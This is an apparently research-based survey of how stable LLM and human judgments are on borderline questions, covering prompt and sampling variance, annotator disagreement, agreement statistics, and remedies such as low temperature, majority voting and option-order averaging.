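Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1, at temperature zero, judge two models' answers to 500 prompts. Yorke gave it each pair in both orders and averaged the two verdicts on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is a tie. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts. The rate was 43.4% for prompts that had scored 0 in a separate run, 33.8% for those half a point from a tie, and about 5% for those with the two strongest preferences.

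Changing the instructions produced a similar pattern. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the prompts whose outcome changed had been 0.69 points from a tie on average, compared with 1.05 for the rest. These points measure how strongly the judge stated its preference, not its token scores, so the result tests the margin account only indirectly.

Other studies used the model's own probabilities. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small changes to French texts and found that most changes from right to wrong answers occurred where the two leading options had been close in probability. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested a model on questions about medical images. When a question whose answer flipped under rewording was randomly paired with one whose answer didn't, the flipped question had the more evenly spread probabilities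 about 82% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's entropy results on moral dilemmas show a similar pattern.

The medical study also shows that a flip doesn't prove the original answer was wrong. Before the researchers retrained it, the model flipped on 74% of questions, yet 78.7% of its original answers were correct.

### How often people disagree with others and with themselves

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 people whether various things belonged to a category, then asked the same people again about a month later. Everyone agreed that cancer is a disease, but they disagreed about less typical cases:

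| Question | First answers | People who changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is a stroke a disease? | 16 to 14 | 11 |
| Is a pumpkin a fruit? | 16 to 14 | 8 |
| Is a leech an insect? | 17 to 13 | 3 |

If everyone had answered at random with those odds, about 15 of the 30 would have changed their answer to each question. The 11 changes on strokes suggest that many people were unsure. On leeches, most people seem to have had settled views but disagreed with each other. The first tallies are almost identical, so only the second round of questions shows this difference.

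For this reason, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should measure how consistently each annotator labels the same items, as well as how well annotators agree with each other.

In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the 1978 data and found a human counterpart to the margin curve. The more typical an item was of its category, the more likely people were to say it belonged, and the probabilities mostly followed a threshold curve. Some items departed from the curve, partly because people didn't know them well.

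Much disagreement in text annotation seems to be between people with clear views. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators judged how one sentence related to another and could choose several labels if they were unsure. They chose only one label in 83% of responses, but often disagreed about which. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that such differences carry information and that researchers shouldn't discard them as errors.

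How often annotators disagree depends heavily on the category. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions. Pairs of them agreed an average of 98.7% of the time on whether a campaign message attacked an opponent. They agreed 53.3% of the time on whether a parliamentary speech used emotive rhetoric, which is little better than tossing coins. They had no training on the tasks and didn't discuss hard cases, so a trained team would probably agree more.

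There is less evidence on how models compare with people who repeat the same task. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person who labelled the topics of news articles twice had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80 with their own earlier labels, and GPT-4o had 0.93. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each one. When the expert repeated the task months later, they chose much the same boundaries but different labels. Each study tested only one person, so neither can establish how consistent people typically are.

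Rewording may affect models more than people. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study from the freelancing company Upwork, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased grading instructions to ten freelancers and five models. They report a Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, of 0.80 for the people and 0.40 for the models. The models' kappa was 0.89 when the instructions were unchanged, so rounding and server noise can't explain most of the drop.

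The size of the gap between people and models is less certain. Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human scores to run from 0 to 1, which could have raised them. Krippendorff's alpha, which is usually close to Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.63 for the same people.

### Whether models waver where people disagree

Nakamura and colleagues also gave their texts to 13 models. In the seven studies where people agreed most, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the three human coders were unanimous and 25% of the time on texts that split them. The figures for the other seven studies were almost the same. Disagreement between models is therefore a useful sign that people will disagree too.

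A single model is a less dependable guide. The researchers ran seven open-weight models ten times on each text at a temperature of 1. They also tried 64 versions of the prompt, made by including or leaving out six parts such as the definition and the classification rules. Six of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | Label changed in ten runs: coders agreed | Label changed in ten runs: coders split | Two prompts disagree: coders agreed | Two prompts disagree: coders split |
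|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11% | 41% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 31% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1% | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1% | 2% | 6% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2% | 2% | 5% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 15% | 19% | 17% |

(The prompt columns cover only the seven studies where people agreed most.)

For GPT-OSS, a label that changes between runs is a fairly good sign that people would disagree. Gemma 3 27B almost never changed its label on a rerun, even for texts the coders disagreed on, so their disagreement showed up only when the prompt was changed. But leaving out a definition or a rule also removes information, so the resulting label changes aren't purely effects of wording.

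Nakamura and colleagues found no significant relationship between disagreement among the models and a text's length, rare words, hedging, negation, unclear pronouns or typing errors. They suggest that the difficulty lies in how a particular rule applies to a particular text. For example, one task was to decide whether a United Nations speech presented climate change as a security threat. A speech about a country's survival could count or not, depending on whether a threat to the country's existence is a "security" matter.

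### What to test when a verdict flips

A flip may come from a borderline case, a model that lacks the concept, or a poorly designed prompt. Each explanation predicts different answers to other questions, so a few extra queries can help tell them apart.

If a model's answers flip because the case is borderline, its answers about clear cases should stay the same under the same wordings. Someone investigating the trampoline question could ask whether planting a hedge and rewiring a kitchen count as landscaping, then change the trampoline job one detail at a time, removing the retaining walls, then the drain, then the pit, until the trampoline stands on the lawn. A model with a workable concept of landscaping should accept the hedge and reject the rewiring every time, and move towards "no" on the trampoline as the earthwork is removed. If a survey finds that people also split over the original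 job, that is strong evidence that it is borderline.

A model that lacks the concept will flip on clear cases too, or its verdicts won't follow the facts. Mistral 7B's results seem to fit this pattern. Its labels varied between prompts about as much on texts that all the coders classified alike as on texts they disagreed about. Its flips are therefore poor evidence that a text is borderline, whether the model had trouble with the categories or only with following the instructions.

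One can test the prompt by repairing it and seeing whether the flips stop. Nakamura and colleagues did this for the task of judging whether American advisers' statements in Cold War crises mainly concerned an adversary's politics or its military. After they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several newer models reached similar levels of agreement with those coders.

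The coders had written the new instructions themselves and had already seen the texts, which may have inflated their agreement. Familiarity can't explain the models' improvement, because they had no memory of the earlier round. But Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions. Revised instructions can fail because the model is weak, so the clear cases need checking as well as the borderline ones.

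Changing a prompt so that the answer stops flipping doesn't always show that the first prompt was faulty. Adding the rule "Any work that involves digging counts as landscaping" would probably stop a model from changing its answer about the trampoline, but people who disagreed about that answer could now disagree about the rule.

### Why a stable verdict can hide a dispute

A model's verdicts can be stable because it ignores the details of the case. For example, three models gave the same verdict for all 138 of Purushothama and colleagues' insurance scenarios.

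The format can also make verdicts more stable. In one setup, Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for its verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions. Outcomes changed on 5.6% of prompts when the judge ran again, compared with 21.2% in the original setup. Both setups compared the same answers, so the answers had not become easier to tell apart. Outcomes also differed between the two setups on 41.6% of prompts, mostly because the judge called many more ties in the new one. The new setup's repeatability is no reason to think its verdicts were better.

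Training can make a model decisive about questions that divide people. Suppose 60% of annotators label a case "yes", and the model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label of an annotator picked at random. If it answers "yes" with probability P, its average reward is

0.6P + 0.4(1 − P) = 0.4 + 0.2P

Suppose 60% of the labels are "yes" and a model is rewarded for matching them. Its expected reward is highest when P, its probability of answering "yes", is 1, so training pushes it to answer "yes" every time. Training to predict text usually uses a logarithmic score, based on the probability the model gave to each label. That score is best when P is 0.6, the actual share of "yes" labels. Modern models go through both kinds of training, so a wide margin between the two answers may reflect either broad agreement among people or a reward for picking the majority's side.

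Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested whether models could predict how annotators would split over hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They compared reasoning models, trained with rewards for answers that a program can check, with chat models built on the same base models. On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons.

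Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions. Ni and colleagues read 40 examples in which a reasoning model and a chat model differed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat model considered how people's backgrounds might affect their answers.

They also found that, in 98% of comparisons on the disputed items, asking the model directly what share of people would say "yes" predicted the human split more accurately than sampling ten answers and counting them. The sampling prompt put that method at a disadvantage, because it asked for the most likely human label, which encourages the majority answer every time. Still, ten identical answers to such a prompt are compatible with a human split of 60 to 40.

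### Whether a borderline case has a right answer

A split verdict includes a mistake only if the case has a right answer. Philosophers disagree about whether borderline cases have one. Their theories of vagueness concern terms with blurred boundaries, so they apply better to "landscaping" than to a dispute over values or a word with two separate senses.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, believe that every vague term has a sharp boundary but that people cannot know where it lies. On this view, the trampoline job either is landscaping or is not. If a model answers "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, exactly one answer is wrong, but nobody can know which. The model would therefore have a definite accuracy on borderline cases, but no benchmark could measure it.

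Supervaluationists such as Kit Fine think usage leaves the boundary open and there are many acceptable ways to draw it. On their view, a statement is true if it holds under every acceptable boundary, false if it holds under none, and otherwise neither. If the trampoline job falls inside some acceptable boundaries and outside others, then "It is landscaping" and "It is not landscaping" both lack a truth value. A model that flatly asserts either one claims too much, even if it gives the same answer every time.

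On this view, an inconsistent set of verdicts can still contain a definite mistake. Suppose a sunken fire pit is closer to a clear case of landscaping than the trampoline is in every relevant way. A model that counts the trampoline as landscaping but not the fire pit has made a mistake, because no acceptable boundary gives both answers.

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees, so that "The trampoline job is landscaping" might be 0.6 true. Neither a plain "yes" nor a plain "no" is then fully right, and a forced choice rounds the answer up or down. The share of yeses across repeated runs doesn't measure that degree of truth, because lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would raise 60 yeses in 100 runs to about 88 without changing how true the sentence is.

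## How to measure stability and separate its sources

The share of yes answers across repeated runs can show how stable a verdict is, though not how true it is, provided that the runs include different wordings. Repeating one wording measures only sampling variance. Trying several wordings once each mixes sampling variance with prompt sensitivity. A stability audit runs several equivalent wordings many times each, so the auditor can work out how much of the variation comes from each source.

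### Setting up the audit

Suppose an official wants to know how stable a model's verdict is on whether the rural nursing grant "relates to DEI". The official first decides what to ask and which facts to include, then pastes the same description of the grant into every prompt. Each run starts a new conversation without web search, because an earlier question or a new fact could change the verdict for reasons unrelated to wording.

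The official then words the question in several ways. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires equivalent wordings to share the same task, inserted text, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Asking for reasons before the verdict is therefore a separate experiment, and its results shouldn't be averaged with the others.

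Human reviewers should check that the wordings are equivalent before anyone sees the model's verdicts. Otherwise someone may discard a wording because its result is inconvenient. Subasic and colleagues asked three annotators to rate whether pairs of their instructions called for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, so even carefully prepared paraphrases did not seem fully interchangeable. Software that scores similarity of meaning is a poor substitute for human checks. It rated the instructions as near-identical, at 0.92 to 0.95, but the models' chance-corrected agreement across them ranged from 0 to 0.7.

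Checking whether two wordings are equivalent is harder for contested questions, because they have no agreed correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how small prompt changes affect benchmark scores, counts a change as harmless if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes no necessary information. For contested questions, reviewers can instead ask whether someone could answer yes to one wording and no to the other without contradicting themselves. By this standard, "relates to DEI" and "is about DEI" are arguably not equivalent, since a grant can touch on a subject without being about it, but reviewers may well disagree over such pairs.

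If the prompt lists the possible answers, "yes" should come first in half of the runs under each wording and "no" in the other half. An official with many grants to classify should test every wording on every grant. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each item only two of their five instructions. Because each instruction went to a different set of items, they could not say whether one was more stable than another.

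The repeats should use the same temperature as the rewordings. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing the prompts at a temperature near zero cut the models' Fleiss' kappa to 0.40. At a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39 even when the prompts were identical. Someone who tested paraphrases at 0.7 without repeating any of them could easily have blamed the wording for variation that sampling would have produced anyway.

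The official should also try other models and report each one separately. Models are chosen deliberately rather than drawn at random, and they share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. In one of Messing's tests, three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Differences in how strict the judges were accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and wording alone for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. A wording that makes one model stricter and another more lenient can have almost no effect on the average, so an audit that only compares averages would miss it. Most of the replies were clearly safe, though, so these percentages are a poor guide to a single contested case.

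Researchers should count refusals and unreadable replies separately. If a model refuses 15 times in 20 and says "yes" the other 5 times, "yes" makes up 100% of its verdicts but 25% of its runs. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records a model's variation as undefined rather than zero when refusals leave fewer than two valid answers, so that a model that always refuses does not look perfectly stable.

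Replies in the wrong format can also make a model look less stable than it is. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 label texts under repeated and paraphrased prompts. When the task was sorting survey answers by political issue, agreement rose sharply once they removed the badly formatted replies. When it was predicting votes from short voter profiles, removing them made little difference, so the instability probably came from the task itself. Removing these replies could make a model look more stable than it is if it breaks the format mainly on close cases, so it is safer to calculate the results both with and without them.

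Finally, the official keeps every prompt, raw reply, date, model version and setting, including those for abandoned wordings. Without the abandoned wordings, nobody else can tell an audit from prompt shopping. Cost is rarely a good reason to skip these steps. Barrie and colleagues' full set of tests cost about $158 with GPT-3.5, and 2% of the texts was enough to show the main pattern on most datasets.

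### Splitting the variation

Suppose that five wordings passed the equivalence check and the official ran each 20 times, with these invented results:

| Wording | Yes in 20 runs | Share of yes, p_k | p_k(1 − p_k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this grant relate to DEI? | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Is this grant related to DEI? | 20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Does this grant have to do with DEI? | 18 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Does this grant concern DEI? | 4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
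| Is this grant about DEI? | 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Average | 12.8 | 0.64 | 0.068 |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of all the verdicts together is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average share of yes. It splits exactly into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k

The mean of p_k(1 − p_k) measures the variation between runs of the same wording, and the variance of p_k measures the variation between wordings. The total variance here is 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.230, of which 0.068 is between runs of the same wording and 0.162, or about 70%, is between wordings.

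By the same figures, two runs of one wording give different verdicts 14% of the time on average, while two runs of different wordings do so 54% of the time. The gap of about 0.41 is the loss from rewording that Bellibatlu and colleagues measure, averaged over every pair of wordings. An official who only repeated the prompt would think the verdict fairly stable, but two officials who phrased the question differently would get different verdicts more often than not.

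An auditor can make this split only by running each wording more than once. With a single run, every p_k is 0 or 1, so p_k(1 − p_k) is always zero and all the variance appears to come from wording. With two runs, on average half of the variation between runs is still counted in the wording part. To correct the estimate of variation between runs, the auditor multiplies the mean of p_k(1 − p_k) by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs per wording. Subtracting the corrected estimate from the total gives the wording part. With 20 runs, the correction only lowers wording's share from 70% to 69%.

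*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that, for this reason, studies with one sample per prompt can overestimate the effect of prompts. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of right and wrong answers in a similar way and attribute up to half of it to small changes in the prompt. They ran each prompt once and describe their estimate as an upper bound.

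### How precise the average is

The official might report that the model answers "yes" 64% of the time. The precision of that figure depends on what it is meant to describe.

Treating the 100 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of

0.64 ± 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.64 ± 0.09

This would suggest that "yes" is clearly the more common verdict. But the runs come in five groups of 20, and runs within a group resemble each other. If the official wants to know about other wordings of the same kind, there are only five observations, one for each wording. Their standard deviation is 0.45, and the usual multiplier for a sample of five is 2.78:

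0.64 ± 2.78 × 0.45 / √5 = 0.64 ± 0.56

That interval runs from 0.08 to above 1, so either verdict could be the more common one. The interval is only a rough guide, because the method assumes a normal distribution and these shares cluster near 0 and 1.

If the official cares only about these five wordings, differences between them add no uncertainty to the average, and the interval is about ±0.05. The first calculation's ±0.09 is wrong for both purposes. It would be right for 100 different wordings run once each.

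Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, give a formula for how much information grouped answers carry. If each group has n answers, a group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers, where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. In the grant example ρ is about 0.73, after allowing for the small number of wordings. Each set of 20 runs is therefore worth about 1.3 independent answers, and all 100 runs are worth fewer than seven. However many runs the official adds, a wording can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about 1.4.

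Zhang and Martinez group answers by item. They had each of seven open-weight models judge ten times whether a worked answer matched a reference answer. In the subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments of one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments. An agency that classifies 500 grants ten times each therefore has far fewer than 5,000 independent verdicts for estimating how many grants relate to DEI.

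Adding cases doesn't make up for using too few wordings. Messing tested this in a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. He used one model and one wording to judge the replies, and calculated intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time. With 2,000 pairs of replies, they contained it only 78% of the time. More data narrowed the interval around the average for that one model and wording, which differed from the average across all models and wordings.

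The official could have used the 100 runs better by running 50 wordings twice each. At the same spread, this would give about ±0.14 and still allow the official to separate the two sources, but writing and checking 50 equivalent wordings takes much more work. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases. Three are enough to discover that wording matters, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) finds that they give only an imprecise estimate of its effect. With the spread in the grant example, three wordings would give ±1.1, which is wider than the whole scale.

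### What a run of identical verdicts rules out

A model that gives the same verdict every time in a short test may still have a substantial chance of giving the other one. If it gives the minority verdict with probability q, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest minority rate that the test has not ruled out at the usual 95% level:

| Runs, all identical | Largest minority rate not ruled out | Chance that two runs disagree at that rate |
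|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 50% |
| 10 | 26% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 24% |
| 60 | 5% | 9% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

So the two wordings that produced 20 yeses in 20 runs could still return "no" about one time in seven. The table also assumes that each run is sampled independently. Sixty identical replies don't measure sampling variance if the software used the same seed each time, or if the provider stored the first reply and kept returning it.

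Finding the majority verdict can take fewer runs, but only when one verdict is much more common than the other. Yagubyan drew small samples from each task's 50 runs and found that it took 11 runs, on average, to recover the 50-run majority with 95% probability. These samples would match the full set somewhat more often than new runs would, because they came from the same 50 runs. Closely split tasks also take more runs than the average. If 60% of a model's answers are "yes", 11 runs produce a "yes" majority only about 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 runs.

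Small tests of wording have the same weakness. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated the smallest loss from rewording that each of their tests could reliably detect. In 36 of the 87 judge-task combinations they considered reliable enough to interpret, the observed loss was smaller than that. A small loss in one of those tests is therefore not evidence that rewording has little effect on the judge.

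### Agreement statistics and when they mislead

Flip rate and entropy describe a single case. Yagubyan's flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the majority answer, understates how often two runs disagree. It understates this more when there are few runs, because the auditor has to estimate the majority from the same runs. With three runs, a yes/no flip rate can only be 0 or 33%, so a model that chooses at random averages 25% instead of 50%.

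Entropy, the measure of spread that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used for moral dilemmas, takes account of every label. In bits (base-2 logarithms, with no division by log 5), it is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. It ignores how similar the labels are, so it depends heavily on how the auditor sorts the replies. The 68 yeses, 18 noes and 14 conditional answers that Lee and Egbert got from ChatGPT about the trampoline have an entropy of 1.22 bits. Counting the conditional answers as yes reduces it to 0.68 bits.

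Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha measure agreement across many cases, after allowing for chance, but they don't work for a single question. With only one case, alpha's observed disagreement and the disagreement expected by chance come from the same runs, so they are equal. Alpha is therefore 0 if even one run in 100 differs from the rest, and undefined if none does.

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels, such as a model's verdicts under two wordings:

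κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two sets would match if the same numbers of yeses and noes fell on cases at random. When a model nearly always says "yes", chance agreement is so high that kappa can collapse. Suppose a model classifies 100 grants under two wordings and disagrees with itself on six of them, three in each direction:

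| | Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes and no equally common | 47 | 47 | 6 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nearly always yes | 94 | 0 | 6 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |

Raters can agree on almost everything and still have a negative kappa, as in the second row. Medical statisticians call this a paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes such cases. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests using another statistic, AC1, when one label accounts for more than about 60% of cases. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate falls as one label becomes more common.

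AC1 isn't always the better choice, though. In the second row, the model said that three grants were unrelated to DEI under each wording, but no grant was in both sets. Kappa is low because the two wordings share none of these exceptions to the model's usual answer, and the agency may care most about those cases. AC1 would also give a perfect score to the three models in the insurance study that returned one verdict for all 138 scenarios. Raw agreement, kappa and the counts of each label are all needed to show what happened.

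Raw agreement is inflated when there are few options, because accidental matches are more likely. In Subasic and colleagues' experiments, identical judgments were more common on yes/no tasks than on tasks with more options (32% against 14%), but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was lower (0.21 against 0.28). *Reliability without Validity* recommends treating chance-corrected agreement as the main measure, and reports that raw agreement of 80% to 85% on a three-label benchmark corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Those figures imply chance agreement of more than 60%, rather than the one-third the paper gives, so the labels were probably less balanced than the paper assumes.

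Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem when one label dominates, but it can handle any number of runs, missing replies and ordered scales. Barrie and colleagues calculate it twice, once with repeated runs as the raters and once with paraphrases. They use 0.8 as a reference point and warn against treating it as a pass mark.

Easy cases can also inflate both statistics. If the official adds 100 grants for road repairs to the second row, and the model says "no" to all of them under both wordings, kappa rises from −0.03 to 0.94, even though the model still flips on the same six grants. An audit of contested questions should therefore report contested cases separately from clear ones.

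### Which prompts the audit represents

The hardest choice in an audit is which wordings to include, because the result can depend more on this choice than on the model's behavior. In the grant example, stricter reviewers might have rejected the "concern" and "about" wordings for narrowing the question. With only the other three wordings, the average is 97% yes, and wording's share of the variance falls from 70% to 7%.

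Weighting the five wordings differently can reverse the result. The 64% average gives them equal weight, but the official has no reason to believe that they are equally common. If four-fifths of the people who ask the question say "concern" or "about", split equally between the two, and the rest are split equally among the other three wordings, the expected share of yes answers is 31%.

A single prompt can greatly change the measured effect of wording. Messing gave models multiple-choice exam questions with four versions of the instructions, and the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in estimated accuracy. He left out a fifth version, which did not ask for a letter, because many of the replies ran on until the software cut them off. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Excluding it was reasonable because it broke his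 rule that every version must request the same answer format, but a user who forgot to ask for a letter would have had the same problem with cut-off replies.

The right set of prompts depends on what the audit is for. If an agency will use one fixed template, repeating that template shows whether applicants would get the same verdict on another day, while testing other wordings shows whether the verdict depends on the agency's choice of words. If thousands of people will type their own questions, the audit should use a sample of what they actually type, including typing errors and leading questions. If the users have a stake in the answer, the average matters less than whether any plausible wording produces the verdict they want.

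A model's accuracy can fall much more when a prompt contains the flaws of ordinary typing than when it is a polished paraphrase. For each type of change to a prompt, Romanou and colleagues measured the largest fall in accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 percentage points from changes such as typing errors and extra spaces but only 0.4 from paraphrases, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardising the language.

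Many audits nevertheless use a language model to write the paraphrases, as Choi did for his contract disputes. Thousands of paraphrases give a precise average for prompts written by that model, but the average for prompts written by people may differ. Some paraphrases also change the meaning. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had a person check about 5,000 machine-written instructions for benchmark tasks, and 84% to 90% were acceptable. Barrie and colleagues vary this drift deliberately, setting their paraphrasing program to make increasingly free rewordings and measuring where agreement falls. A fall is expected once the rewordings are garbled, but a fall among close ones suggests that the model is fragile.

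Statistical methods can make it cheaper to cover a large set of prompts, but someone still has to supply the set. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate how a model would perform under each of 100 prompt templates from only a small part of the possible runs. They spread the runs evenly over templates and questions, then fit a model borrowed from educational testing. In its simplest form,

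P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

where θ_i measures how well template i works and β_j how hard question j is. Each run provides information about both its template and its question, so the method can fill in combinations that nobody ran. On a large set of exam questions, it accurately estimated the spread of results across the 100 templates for the cost of testing two templates in full. An evaluator can then read off the median, or the fifth percentile to see how the model does for people who write poor prompts.

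The same equation could describe verdicts on contested questions if "yes" replaced "correct", but fitting it requires many cases, so it can't be used for a single grant. It also assumes that a wording that makes "yes" more likely does so for every case and leaves the cases ranked in the same order. That assumption fails when a model answers as if the word "not" were missing, as one Llama model seemed to do in the insurance study, because this reverses the order of strong and weak claims.

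Maia Polo and colleagues say that how to choose the set of prompts remains an open question. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that researchers should compare the effect of any prompt change with the effect of harmless rewordings, but it also leaves a formal definition of acceptable rewordings to future work. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a handful of wordings as a sample. Messing does, which lets him calculate intervals for wordings he never tried. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat their instructions as a fixed set and limit their conclusions to those instructions. Their approach is safer when the auditor has written the wordings by hand, because such wordings are not a random sample from a larger set. The official with five hand-written questions can say with some confidence how the model answers each one, but the ±0.56 gives at best a rough idea of the uncertainty for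 questions that other people would ask.

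## What reduces the variation, and what each remedy leaves in place

An auditor who finds unstable verdicts can lower the temperature, take a vote, write a definition, query other models or send hard cases to a person. Most of these steps remove one source of variation and leave the others, and some make the remaining variation harder to notice.

### Low temperature and majority voting

Setting the temperature to zero stops the random draw without adding computation. Deterministic serving software also removes the rounding differences, but it slows the model down. A faster variant rechecks only the tokens where the two leading candidates nearly tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that these make up 8% to 18.6% of tokens. They also trained a small model with a penalty to reduce near-ties. Batching then changed 35% fewer tokens, but accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 35.9% to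 33.1%, and some replies still changed.

Majority voting takes the most common verdict over n runs of the same prompt. (Researchers call this self-consistency when each run writes its own reasoning first.) If n is odd and each run returns "yes" with probability P, the vote returns "yes" with probability

P(majority yes) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of C(n, k) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

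Suppose two equivalent wordings of the trampoline question give margins of 0.4 and −0.4. At temperature 1, the first returns "yes" 60% of the time and the second 40%.

| Method | "Yes" under first wording | "Yes" under second wording | Two results disagree: same wording | Two results disagree: different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| One run, temperature 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
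| One run, temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vote of 11 runs, temperature 1 | 75% | 25% | 37% | 63% |
| Vote of 101 runs, temperature 1 | 98% | 2% | 4% | 96% |

A vote of 101 runs comes out "yes" about 98% of the time under the first wording and "no" equally often under the second. The last two columns always add up to 100%, so in this example every disagreement that voting removes between runs of one wording reappears between the two wordings. Someone who tries only the first wording gets the same winner almost every time and has less reason than without voting to suspect that the wording matters. The tally, typically about 61 to 40, would at least show that the vote was close, but temperature zero hides that too.

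*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same trade-off from a pair of opposed prompts and then measures it. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, chose the better of two answers on 40 items, with 48 wordings, both answer orders and four runs of each combination. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the chance that two identical runs of Qwen disagreed from 35% to 0.6%. The extra disagreement due to wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points, and that due to order from 5.5 to 17.8. Gemma's figures changed in the same directions, but by less.

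Overall, the lower temperature still raised agreement between two Qwen runs with different wordings from 57% to 71%, presumably because both wordings favored the same answer on most items. On those items, voting and a low temperature both increase agreement. They reduce it only where equivalent wordings favor opposite answers, which is more likely with contested questions.

Some AI judges repeat their answers so consistently that voting across repeated runs doesn't help. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave each item the same coherence rating on every repeat, but rewording the instruction changed a third of its ratings.

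When a question has a right answer, voting improves accuracy only if the model is right more often than not. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that voting over repeated runs made models better at checking the work of AI agents, with the larger gains on coding tasks. By the formula above, though, if a model answers a yes/no question correctly in 40% of runs, a majority vote over 101 runs would be wrong 98% of the time.

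Voting also takes more runs on tasks with less consistent verdicts, where it is most needed. Three runs were enough to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability on the steadier half of Yagubyan's tasks, but the rest needed 15 runs to reach 90%.

### Averaging over option orders

Asking the question once with the options in each order and combining the answers cancels a constant bias towards the first or last option, but doubles the number of queries. Reordering the evidence can help in the same way. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a small model got 186 of 300 claims right when asked once, and 196 when asked five times with the source passages in different orders.

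Combining only two answers often produces a tie. When a case is close enough for a swap to flip the verdict, a model at temperature zero answers "related" once and "not related" once. Feng and colleagues combined four votes, from two wordings in both orders, and Qwen's votes split evenly 19% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 39% of the time at zero. Across several rounds of testing at zero, the model had picked whichever answer came first in 905 of 929 ties.

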